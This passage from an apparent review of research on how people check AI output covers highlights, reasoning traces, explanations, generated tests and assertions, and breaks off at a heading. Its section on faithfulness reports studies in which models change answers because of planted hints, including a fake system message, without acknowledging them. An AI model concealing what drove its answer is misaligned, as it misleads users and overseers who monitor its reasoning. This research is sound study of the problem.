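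Participants most liked the version with colours on every phrase. In the first experiment they also rated it easier to check than plain text (4.74 against 4.29), but in the second the difference was not significant, and a number on every word made checking seem harder. These ratings don't measure whether people caught more errors. Participants also always saw the plain version first, so some of the difference in ratings could come from the order.

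Xu and colleagues had 26 professionals who had worked on climate stories use their tool to develop story ideas, for 20 minutes with coloured underlines and 20 minutes without. Both versions had numbered citations. With the underlines, reported trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7, and participants moved the mouse over citations and quotations an average of 21.4 times, compared with 3.5 without them.

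This overstates the increase in checking, because almost 95% of these mouse movements were over the underlines, which the plain version did not have. Participants opened 2.6 source documents with the underlines and 1.8 without, but the difference was not significant. More of the visits lasted under 30 seconds with the underlines, perhaps because clicking an underlined quotation led straight to the passage. The colours did direct attention. Among the 18 people who used both the underlines and the citation numbers, each red or yellow underline drew 3.2 mouse movements and each green one 0.9. But Xu and colleagues did not record whether participants then left the false quotations out of their scripts, so the effect on detection is unknown.

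### How people read unmarked text

Highlights also change how people read the unmarked text. In the example with 20 claims, one of the 15 unmarked claims is wrong. An unmarked claim therefore has about a 7% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for all the claims, so the lack of a highlight does little to show that a claim is right. Several programmers interviewed by Vasconcelos and colleagues assumed that unmarked code was correct, as most people do with words a spellchecker leaves unmarked. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

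Their base 7 task allowed a small test of this. Besides the extra zero that the edit model highlighted, the code mishandled a special case that was neither highlighted nor covered by the tests. Three of the nine people with the edit model's highlights fixed the rest and missed this, compared with two of 11 with plain code and three of ten with token probabilities. The numbers are too small to show a difference. But those who missed it with the edit model's highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for plain code and 9.1 for token probabilities. They may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlight.

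The translators working into Italian changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12–16% with them, so the highlights seem to have prompted extra edits. Those working into Dutch changed 14% without highlights and 9–11% with them, and concentrated their edits on the highlighted words. They may have trusted the unmarked text too much, or made fewer unnecessary changes. But some translators, after finding errors that the tool had missed, ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

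Red shading may have reassured people in a similar way in the medical experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues think that cues on single words offer local reassurance, which would explain why people accepted more answers of both kinds. A wrong answer with mostly predictable words has little red shading. One participant who saw the shading wanted to double-check when many words were red, which suggests they felt less need to when few were.

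Highlighting existing text cannot show that something is missing. The base 7 code lacked a line for the special case, so there was no token to highlight. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where something may have been left out, but a program would first have to detect the omission.

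## Worked reasoning and explanations

Worked reasoning breaks an answer into statements that a reader can check one at a time, so unlike a highlight, it may show what is wrong as well as where to look. But most of the explanations described so far made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Explanations come in several kinds, and some give the reader much more to check than others.

### Four kinds of explanation

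Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, can produce reasoning traces of more than a hundred steps, including false starts and corrections.

Users of the best-known chatbots rarely see the model's full reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead. A summary is tidier, but it may leave out the step that contains the mistake.

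A post-hoc explanation can come from a different model, which receives the question and the answer and has to explain why the answer is right. That explanation may have nothing to do with how the first model reached the answer.

A derivation is a series of statements that together establish the answer, each of which the reader can check against a source, a calculation or an earlier statement. For the town's library visits, it might be:

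1. The annual review gives 50,000 visits for 2024.
2. The same review gives 54,000 visits for 2025.
3. 54,000 ÷ 50,000 = 1.08.
4. Visits therefore rose 8%.

Traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations differ in how they are produced, whereas a derivation is defined by what the reader can do with it. So a trace may contain a derivation among its false starts, and a whole post-hoc explanation may be a derivation.

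### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Readers cannot easily tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer. Researchers therefore often add something to the question that could influence the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, uses the example of a question that asks for 15 + 27 and includes a fake system message giving the answer as 40. The model writes "15 + 27 = 40" and answers 40 without mentioning the message. The answer seems to have come from the message, although the explanation presents it as the result of addition.

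Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large test of this kind on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, such as one that played on models' tendency to agree with people. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer and counted how often the model's reasoning acknowledged this:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers changed by a hint

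The rate ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. In an earlier test that Young cites, which used the same kinds of hints, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The models in Young's test date from early 2026 or before, so current models may do better or worse.

In a keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their final answers. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and written to support a conclusion. In either case, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

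These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. Three ways of scoring Young's 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Mehta reports a much lower rate for 11 models tested in December 2025, which mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials, but that includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. When asked afterwards, the models reported noticing a hint in 99.4% of trials. This is weak evidence that they had concealed it, because the question suggested that there was one. In a separate test, models told to look for hints reported them in 68.2% of cases where there were none.

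*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model might have worked through the steps it lists and also have been swayed by the hint. In its experiments, models wrote several explanations for the same question. With 16 attempts, one small model mentioned a hint attributed to a professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. Two other models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with hints hidden in the formatting or metadata. Users normally see only one explanation, so they may not see the hint's influence, whether the explanation is incomplete or unfaithful.

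Young describes earlier experiments that cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning steps probably did little to produce it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a lot by task. Young also describes an approach in which the model translates the question into a program or logical formulas, and ordinary software computes the answer from them. The program or formulas then accurately show how the answer was computed, but this works only for questions that can be put into such a form.

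*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats faithfulness and validity as separate properties, pointing out that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect. The library script, for example, is an exact record of how the system reached its wrong total.

### Why an unfaithful derivation can still be useful

Fok and Weld's verifiability argument applies to worked reasoning too. A reader who adds 15 and 27 gets 42 and can reject the model's answer without knowing about the planted line. If the planted answer had been 42 and the model had copied it, the model's explanation would be just as unfaithful, but the reader's addition would show that the answer was right.

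A derivation written after the answer can therefore be a better checking aid than a real trace. For the library report, a model could guess the 8% and then write the four-line derivation, and a reader with the review could still confirm it in under a minute. The script's log would be accurate, but the reader would have to find a duplicated row.

The argument holds only if the reader can check every step, including the facts the reasoning starts from. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model working out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace puts the launch in 1992 and subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is correct, but the telescope was launched in 1990, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic would accept an answer that is two years too low.

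The tool ReasonDiag checks the factual claims and the inferences in a reasoning trace separately. It splits the trace into sentences and sets aside those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". It searches the web for evidence on the factual claims, and turns the inferences into formulas that a logic program can test against the earlier steps. If sources conflict or the search finds no evidence, the tool flags the claim and leaves the decision to the user. A language model does part of the splitting and translating, so it can introduce mistakes.

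Nine experienced users examined a faulty trace for the same project and explained why they found it hard to check. The trace was long and repetitive, and it backtracked, so they lost track of which conclusion rested on which premise. They also had to leave the trace to look things up. Sixteen people later tried ReasonDiag and found it helpful for locating errors and their causes. That evidence comes from interviews, so it does not measure how many more errors people would catch with the tool.

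A derivation also has to cover everything the answer depends on. An argument for hiring someone may leave out a bad reference even if each step is true. For recommendations like this, often no set of steps settles the matter, so faithfulness becomes important again. An AI might recommend a candidate because the prompt mentioned that the manager liked her, but give her experience as the reason. Everything it says about her experience may be accurate, but a reader who checks those statements is checking reasons that did not decide the recommendation. Faithfulness also matters to people who monitor models for misbehaviour, because they want to know what the model responds to, not just whether one answer is right.

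### Convincing explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people read an explanation instead of the evidence behind it. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had based on Wikipedia and written to be misleading. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. A third group saw the claims with a short paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and reasons based on the same ten paragraphs.

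| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People checked claims in less than half the time when they used explanations instead of the paragraphs, and were about as accurate overall. But people who read explanations caught only 35% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, and did worse on those claims than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they were not noticing problems and looking more closely. Several said the explanation was convincing because it quoted the paragraphs, even where the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

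ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Based on the figures in the table, explanations give higher overall accuracy than paragraphs when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, although people would still accept about two-thirds of its wrong verdicts.

### Arguments on both sides

Si and colleagues also tried a two-sided explanation, which argues both for and against a claim. One claim they used, which is true, is that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's supporting argument cites the Voyager 2 flyby and the planet's 14 known moons. Its argument against the claim counts proposals for future missions as visits and states that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. A reader who knows nothing about Neptune can compare the two arguments and see that the second makes no sense.

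People relied less on wrong explanations when they saw both sides, but their overall accuracy was no better than with the Wikipedia paragraphs. They also did no better with the paragraphs plus a one-sided explanation than with the paragraphs alone. The two-sided version left out ChatGPT's verdict, which the one-sided version included, and this may partly explain why people accepted fewer wrong verdicts.

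Palod and colleagues kept the AI's answer on the screen in every condition. They gave 125 high-school graduates difficult physics, chemistry and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. They chose people who knew enough to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems themselves.

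Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw the answer alone, one saw it with R1's full trace, and one saw it with a summary of the trace. The other two saw it with a post-hoc explanation from another model, which gave one group arguments that the answer was right and the other group arguments on both sides.

The paper reports accuracy and the correct-acceptance rate. Since half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of the correct-acceptance rate and the detection rate, so

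detection rate = 2 × accuracy − correct-acceptance rate

With the answer alone, this is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9, or 46.7%.

| What people saw | Correct-acceptance rate | Detection rate (derived) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| Answer and one-sided explanation | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
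| Answer and two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

Another table in the paper gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which implies slightly different detection rates (for example, 45.8% for the answer alone and 46.0% for the trace). In both tables, people caught the most errors with the two-sided explanation and the fewest with the one-sided explanation.

The full trace and the two-sided explanation gave the same accuracy, 60.4%, although the abstract describes the two-sided explanation as the only condition that really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With the trace, people accepted 76.0% of right answers and 55.2% of wrong ones, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. With the two-sided explanation, they accepted 67.7% and 46.9%, which is the same gap. The trace made people more likely to accept answers in general, and the two-sided explanation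 had much less of this effect. The two-sided explanation is better for a user who cares most about missed errors, but if these rates held for a more accurate AI, the trace would give higher overall accuracy.

The paper also states that traces and one-sided explanations raised "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but its figures show that both lowered it. The share was 47.3% with the answer alone, 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation.

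The differences in detection are also small for an experiment of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, and the group shown two-sided explanations caught about six more than the group shown only the answer. Chance could easily produce that difference. The result justifies running a larger experiment, but it does not yet justify adding two-sided explanations to a product.

The effect of two-sided explanations may also depend on how much people already know. On problems they said they could solve immediately, people judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5% with a two-sided one. On problems they thought they might solve given time, the figures were 47.4% and 64.0%. Two-sided explanations may help people who are unsure and distract those who already know the answer, but these subgroups are even smaller.

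Participants seem to have judged answers by how good the explanations looked. Palod and colleagues asked them whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found an explanation helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. People rated one-sided explanations helpful most often (83.0%) and R1's real traces least often (56.5%), even though a different model wrote the one-sided explanations without access to R1's reasoning.

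The experiment was designed to give participants little chance of checking the steps, so it shows how people respond to reasoning they can follow but not verify. It did not test derivations that readers can confirm line by line.

### Trust without better answers

In a larger experiment, people liked the AI's reasoning more than it helped them. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI at least once per problem and could ask it further questions. The researchers chose five problems the AI answered correctly and five it answered incorrectly, so copying every answer would have given a score of 5.

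| What people saw | Average score (out of 10) | Own estimate of score | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary of the reasoning, with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then the answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is fairer because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust but barely changed scores. People in both groups thought they had solved about eight problems when they had solved about six.

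People with full traces scored significantly lower than the other two groups, but the traces may not be the reason. GPT-5's full trace is not available, so this group used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models gave equally accurate answers to the ten problems, but one may have handled follow-up questions better. The group also had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues intended this to make people think for themselves first, and it may have changed how they used the AI's help.

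The experiment's score combines wrong answers avoided with right answers accepted, so it does not show how many of the AI's errors people caught. Whole sessions averaged 43 minutes with answers alone, 51 with traces and 59 with summaries, but these times don't cleanly measure checking because people who saw reasoning also had to answer extra questions about it after every problem.

A sentence at the end of the reasoning can change how readily people accept an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people factual questions with an AI answer and step-by-step reasons, some sound and some with a planted flaw. The reasons were followed by a sentence saying the AI was confident in its reasoning, a sentence saying it was unsure, or no such sentence. People accepted 96% of answers after the confident sentence, 91% with no sentence and 84% after the unsure one. The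 added sentences gave no information about the question, and the researchers had not tied them to how reliable the reasoning was.

Flaws in the reasons had a smaller effect, lowering acceptance from 94% to 86%. In Sun and colleagues' example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then notes that the city is on the Atlantic and concludes that it is not on the West Coast. The answer is right despite the flaw, so rejecting it would have been a mistake. The result shows that some people notice bad reasoning and trust it less, but not that they catch more wrong answers. Showing the reasons at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

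Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people give less weight to something they know and the AI does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others and which they knew the AI could not see. They made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, and they earned money for each correct decision.

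On the second set, people who saw only the recommendation ended up agreeing with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with long reasoning. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning, and 15.0 with long reasoning.

Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. The agreement figures support this, but the smaller improvements are harder to interpret. Reasoning had modestly raised accuracy on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good strategy, so the groups that saw it started higher and had less room to improve. The effect on agreement was only about four points. Still, checking the steps would not reveal this kind of error. The AI's argument about education and experience could be sound and still lead to the wrong decision, because it did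 not include the most important score.

### Finding the faulty step

Some experiments ask people to find the mistake in a piece of reasoning, which is closer to the purpose of a checkable derivation. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve maths, logic and factual problems in six formats. They kept only the problems it answered correctly in all six, then planted a single error in some of the reasoning. Fifty people looked for errors, pointed to the faulty step if they found one, and later chose their preferred format.

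| Format | People who preferred it | Errors reported in sound reasoning | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan first, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordered smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then filled in | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Majority answer among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

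People found the faulty step most often and raised the fewest false alarms with plain step-by-step text. They did much worse on both counts with the most popular format, a plan followed by the steps. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check.

This conclusion is plausible but rests on small numbers. The favourite format won by 13 votes to 11. Each person looked for errors in one piece of reasoning per format, so each figure in the last two columns is based on roughly two dozen judgements. The 7.7% false-alarm rate matches two mistakes in 26, and 19.2% matches five. The comparison also mixes different material, because on the factual problems the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats. Every final answer was right, so the experiment measured how well people found a flaw in the reasoning, not whether they would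 have rejected a wrong answer.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the reasoning the same and changed only how people could move through it. They used solutions to grade-school maths problems, such as finding the area of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. Each step is easy to confirm. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, and the area is 50 square feet.

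The first version showed the solution as ordinary text. The second showed one step at a time, with buttons to move back and forth and a colour for each quantity. The third showed the steps as lines of simple code that people could run one by one, and the last showed them as a diagram with arrows between the numbers. All three interactive versions kept the question and a list of its key figures beside the solution. Each of the 125 students judged ten solutions in one version, and the software logged how long each judgement took.

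| Version | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students with any of the interactive versions judged significantly more solutions correctly than those with ordinary text and were better at finding the faulty step. They were also five to seven seconds faster on average, but the standard deviation was about 40 seconds, and none of the differences in time between individual versions was significant.

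Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any version. The accuracy figures therefore almost entirely measure how often students caught wrong solutions. With only one correct solution per student, the experiment can hardly show whether the interactive versions made people reject good work. The figures for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because a student cannot get those right by rejecting everything. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the step and time. That statistic is very unlikely to be correct for all three, which makes the overall test for time especially doubtful.

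In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) came closer to building a derivation in the sense used here. Llama 3.3 70B wrote each step to stand alone, with its goal, assumptions and result. Clicking on a step highlighted the earlier steps it relied on. Readers who found a mistake could write a correction at that point, and the model would redo everything after it.

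Eighty people checked four solutions to grade-school maths problems, either in a new form or as ordinary step-by-step text. Two of the solutions were wrong because of the model's own errors. People rated the new form as significantly more useful and easier to use, but they judged 62% of solutions correctly with it and 68% with ordinary text, a difference that was not significant. Among people who recognised at least one mistake, feedback led to a correct answer 36% of the time with the new form and 60% with ordinary text. This difference was also not significant, and the groups had only 13 and 24 people.

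Length is a likely reason. Writing out the context for every step made the reasoning about three times as long, roughly 1,090 tokens against 345, and Schröppel suggests that the extra reading cancelled any benefit from steps being easier to check. Zhou and colleagues' versions added no new reasoning and let people see one piece at a time or the whole structure at once. The experiments also used different kinds of errors. Zhou and colleagues used mistakes planted at known steps, whereas a model's own mistake may be a misreading of the question that runs consistently through every step. Checking each step against the one before it would not catch such a mistake, so the reader would have to go back to the question.

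## Generated tests, assertions and machine-checked proofs

A computer runs the tests, so a programmer can see in seconds whether the code passes instead of following each step. But the computer only compares the program's result with an expected result that a person or a model wrote.

A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result for one input. It does not show how the program handles other inputs, or whether the expected result is right. In the library example, the system could write a test by running its own faulty script and copying the answer, 60,000 visits for 2025, as the expected result. The faulty script would pass every time, while a corrected script that ignored the repeated row would return 54,000 and fail.

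### Mistakes that code and tests share

A model that misreads a request can make the same mistake in both the program and its tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has already seen a faulty program. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write Python programs for three standard sets of tasks. They kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, except those that failed more than half of the tests supplied with the task, because their faults would be too easy to find. A new test counted as catching a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

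Tests that the models wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

Tests written from both the description and the faulty code caught 13.2 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. That was little better than tests written from the code alone, which caught 15.1 points fewer. The models seem to have relied mostly on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step, summarise the code first or question their own tests did not close the gap. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned its own tests, it wrote 7,789 of them, against 4,374 from the description alone, and still caught fewer faults. The tests ran almost every line of the programs in nearly all conditions, so Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the problem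 lay in the tests' expected results.

Even the better arrangement missed three out of four faults, partly because the researchers picked the fault hardest to expose for each task and used mostly small, cheap models. A shared misreading may also contribute, because a fresh conversation removes the faulty code but not the model's tendency to misunderstand the request.

Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, is a poor warning sign here. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage can correlate moderately with bug detection when models write tests from bug-free code, but found no such correlation when they wrote them from buggy code.

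Some mistakes come from a model having its facts wrong. The independent researcher Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in five functions that follow published industry rules and asked four AI reviewers to find them. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, which should be 30 and 45 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved the code in all five runs and gave the swapped figures as the official rule, while Gemini caught the error in all five. None of the four reviewers caught a breach of a medical coding rule. Tests based on the rules caught every bug, although Zietsman knew where the bugs were and aimed the tests at them. The experiment was tiny and tested reviewers, not test writers, but a model that has a rule wrong would presumably make the same mistake in its tests.

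### How TiCoder asks the user about a test

People usually know what they meant by a request, and can judge an example more easily than a whole program. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a tool called TiCoder on this idea. In their example, a user asks for a function that returns true if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore, without making clear that they want exactly two sequences, as in "aa_bb".

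TiCoder works as follows:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It ranks the tests by how evenly they split the candidates.
4. It shows the user the top test and asks whether the program should pass it.
5. It removes the candidates that contradict the answer, then repeats the last two steps or stops.

At the end, the user gets the approved tests and the remaining programs. The ranking uses the number of candidates that pass a test (*P*) and the number that fail it (*F*), ignoring programs that crash:

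score = min(*P*, *F*) ÷ max(*P*, *F*)

A test scores 0 if all the candidates pass it or all fail it. A test that splits them evenly scores 1, and either answer from the user removes half of them. A test that nine candidates pass and one fails scores 0.11, because the likely answer would remove only one candidate.

Suppose the model writes three programs. Program A wrongly accepts strings that start with a capital letter or have more than two sequences, B wrongly accepts only those with more than two sequences, and C is correct.

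| Test | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a string that starts with a capital | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/2 |
| Accepts "aa_bb_cc" | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/2 |
| Accepts "aa_bb" | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

If TiCoder asks whether "aa_bb_cc" should be accepted and the user says no, it removes A and B and leaves only the correct program. If it asks about the capital letter first and the user says no, it removes only A. The "aa_bb_cc" test then splits the other two programs evenly and scores 1, so TiCoder asks about it next. The user can also answer that a question makes no sense, for example if it asks for the square root of a negative number, and TiCoder then removes nothing.

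Without the user's answers, TiCoder ranks programs by how many tests they pass. Program A would come first because it passes all three, but two of those tests contain the same mistakes as A. The generated tests become useful evidence only once a person has said which are right.

### TiCoder with real and simulated users

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers from industry and universities three short tasks each. Each task came with five programs, one of them correct, and participants had to say which, if any, was right. They could run the code. For one task they saw all five programs. For another they first judged two generated tests as pass or fail, and for the third they typed the result that each of two tests should expect. In these last two tasks, TiCoder then removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

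| What people did | Correct choices | Seconds per task | Mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared five programs | 40% | 328 | 45.5 |
| Judged tests as pass or fail first | 84% | 284 | 28.0 |
| Typed the expected results first | 64% | 254 | 29.5 |

The gain in correct choices was significant for the pass-or-fail version but not for the version where people typed results. Both versions significantly lowered self-rated mental load, but the differences in time were not significant.

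The gain in correctness may have come partly from seeing tests and partly from having fewer wrong programs to compare. After correct answers, participants had three or four programs left instead of five, which raised the chance of guessing correctly from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That is too little to explain a rise from 40% to 84%, but the experiment did not separate the two effects. Fakhoury and colleagues had also chosen tests that would remove one or two of the programs, and real generated tests may not be as useful.

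A user's incorrect answer about a test does more harm in TiCoder than in an ordinary test run, because the tool removes the correct program. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test that expected 0 approved it, but when people had to type the result themselves, half typed 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that people might not have caught a test that wrongly expected 3. Participants rejected the wrong tests in the underscore task, where the expected results were easier to judge.

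The paper's larger figure, an average gain of about 46 percentage points in the accuracy of generated code, came from a simulation rather than from these programmers. Fakhoury and colleagues simulated the user by having a hidden correct program answer up to five questions per task. Accuracy here means how often the first program TiCoder offers is correct. The simulated user never gets a test wrong, and the researchers call the result an upper bound.

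The 46 points also seem to depend on which models were averaged. The average gain works out at about 34 points across the seven models for which Fakhoury and colleagues list results. GPT-3.5 and the two versions of GPT-4, which were the most accurate to begin with, gained between 16 and 22 points.

### Watching the program run

Another way to avoid a wrong expected result is to show the programmer what the program does. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, built a live programming editor for Python, which displays the values of variables beside each line and updates them as the programmer edits. The programmer still has to decide whether the values are right, but no longer has to add print statements and rerun the code to see them.

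Seventeen people, mostly students, worked on two tasks, with five AI suggestions and ten minutes for each. Eight people had the live display, and nine had an ordinary button for running the code. One task was to write a program that found the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie, and none of the suggestions was correct. The other was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two suggestions were correct.

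All eight people with the live display judged the suggestions correctly in both tasks. Of the nine without it, three submitted a wrong program for the letter pairs without noticing, and three ran out of time on the table before they finished judging the suggestions. The difference between the groups was not significant in either task (*p* = 0.206), and neither was the difference in time. The results favour live programming, but the study was too small to confirm a benefit.

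The mistakes suggest why the display might help. One of the three people who submitted a wrong program had not run it. Another chose a suggestion partly because a comment said it settled ties alphabetically, which the code did not do. Five of the eight people with the live display noticed that two pairs had the same count. They could see this because the researchers' example contained a tie, and with a string without a tie, the values on the screen would have looked fine.

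Live programming also lowered mental load on four of five measures for the table task, but not for the letter-pair task. The letter-pair programs all needed fixing, and Ferdowsi and colleagues think the effort people spent repairing them outweighed the effort they saved in checking.

### Can programmers judge an assertion?

A test in TiCoder shows one input and one result, while an assertion can state a condition that should hold for every input. A short assertion might therefore replace dozens of tests, but only if the programmer can tell that the condition is right.

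*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, could judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with an assertion about what the function should return. Participants could assume that the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion was. An assertion counted as wrong if it failed for at least one correct result.

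Programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct and 49.0% of the wrong ones as wrong. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. They took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Neither general programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who would do better.

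The largest gap came from a function that returns the sorted values two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion, with its variables renamed, was:

`result == sorted([v for v in first if v in second and result.count(v) == 1])`

The assertion keeps each value in the first list that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the result, sorts these values, and compares them with the result. The last condition counts repeats in the wrong list, so it doesn't remove them, although it looks as if it does.

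If the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4], the correct result is [1]. The assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, because 1 is in the second list and appears once in the result. It then compares [1, 1] with [1] and fails, although the function is correct. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct version as correct. The groups were small, and these percentages would fit 1 person out of 10 and 12 out of 13.

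The wrong assertion passes on both worked examples in the function's description because neither has a repeated value in the first list. In a follow-up with ten programmers who thought aloud, participants looked for inputs that would break an assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They found an assertion easier to judge when they could match each part of it to a phrase in the description.

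Kaufman and colleagues also added written comments that explained the assertions. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others left out a condition, added one or did both. No type of comment significantly improved accuracy. People judged 54.3% of assertions correctly when the comment left out a condition, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment. Their accuracy with these incomplete comments was significantly lower than with exact ones. But incomplete comments raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. This resembles the experiments in the previous section, where explanations could raise trust without improving judgement.

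The experiment measured how well people judge assertions. It does not show whether assertions help people find errors in programs, because participants could assume the function was right and nobody judged faulty code with and without assertions. A wrong assertion of this kind fails as soon as someone runs it on a suitable input, and the programmer then has to work out whether the program or the assertion is wrong. An incomplete assertion is harder to notice because it passes on both correct and incorrect programs. Programmers rated assertions that catch more bugs as more complete, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

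### What mutation testing measures

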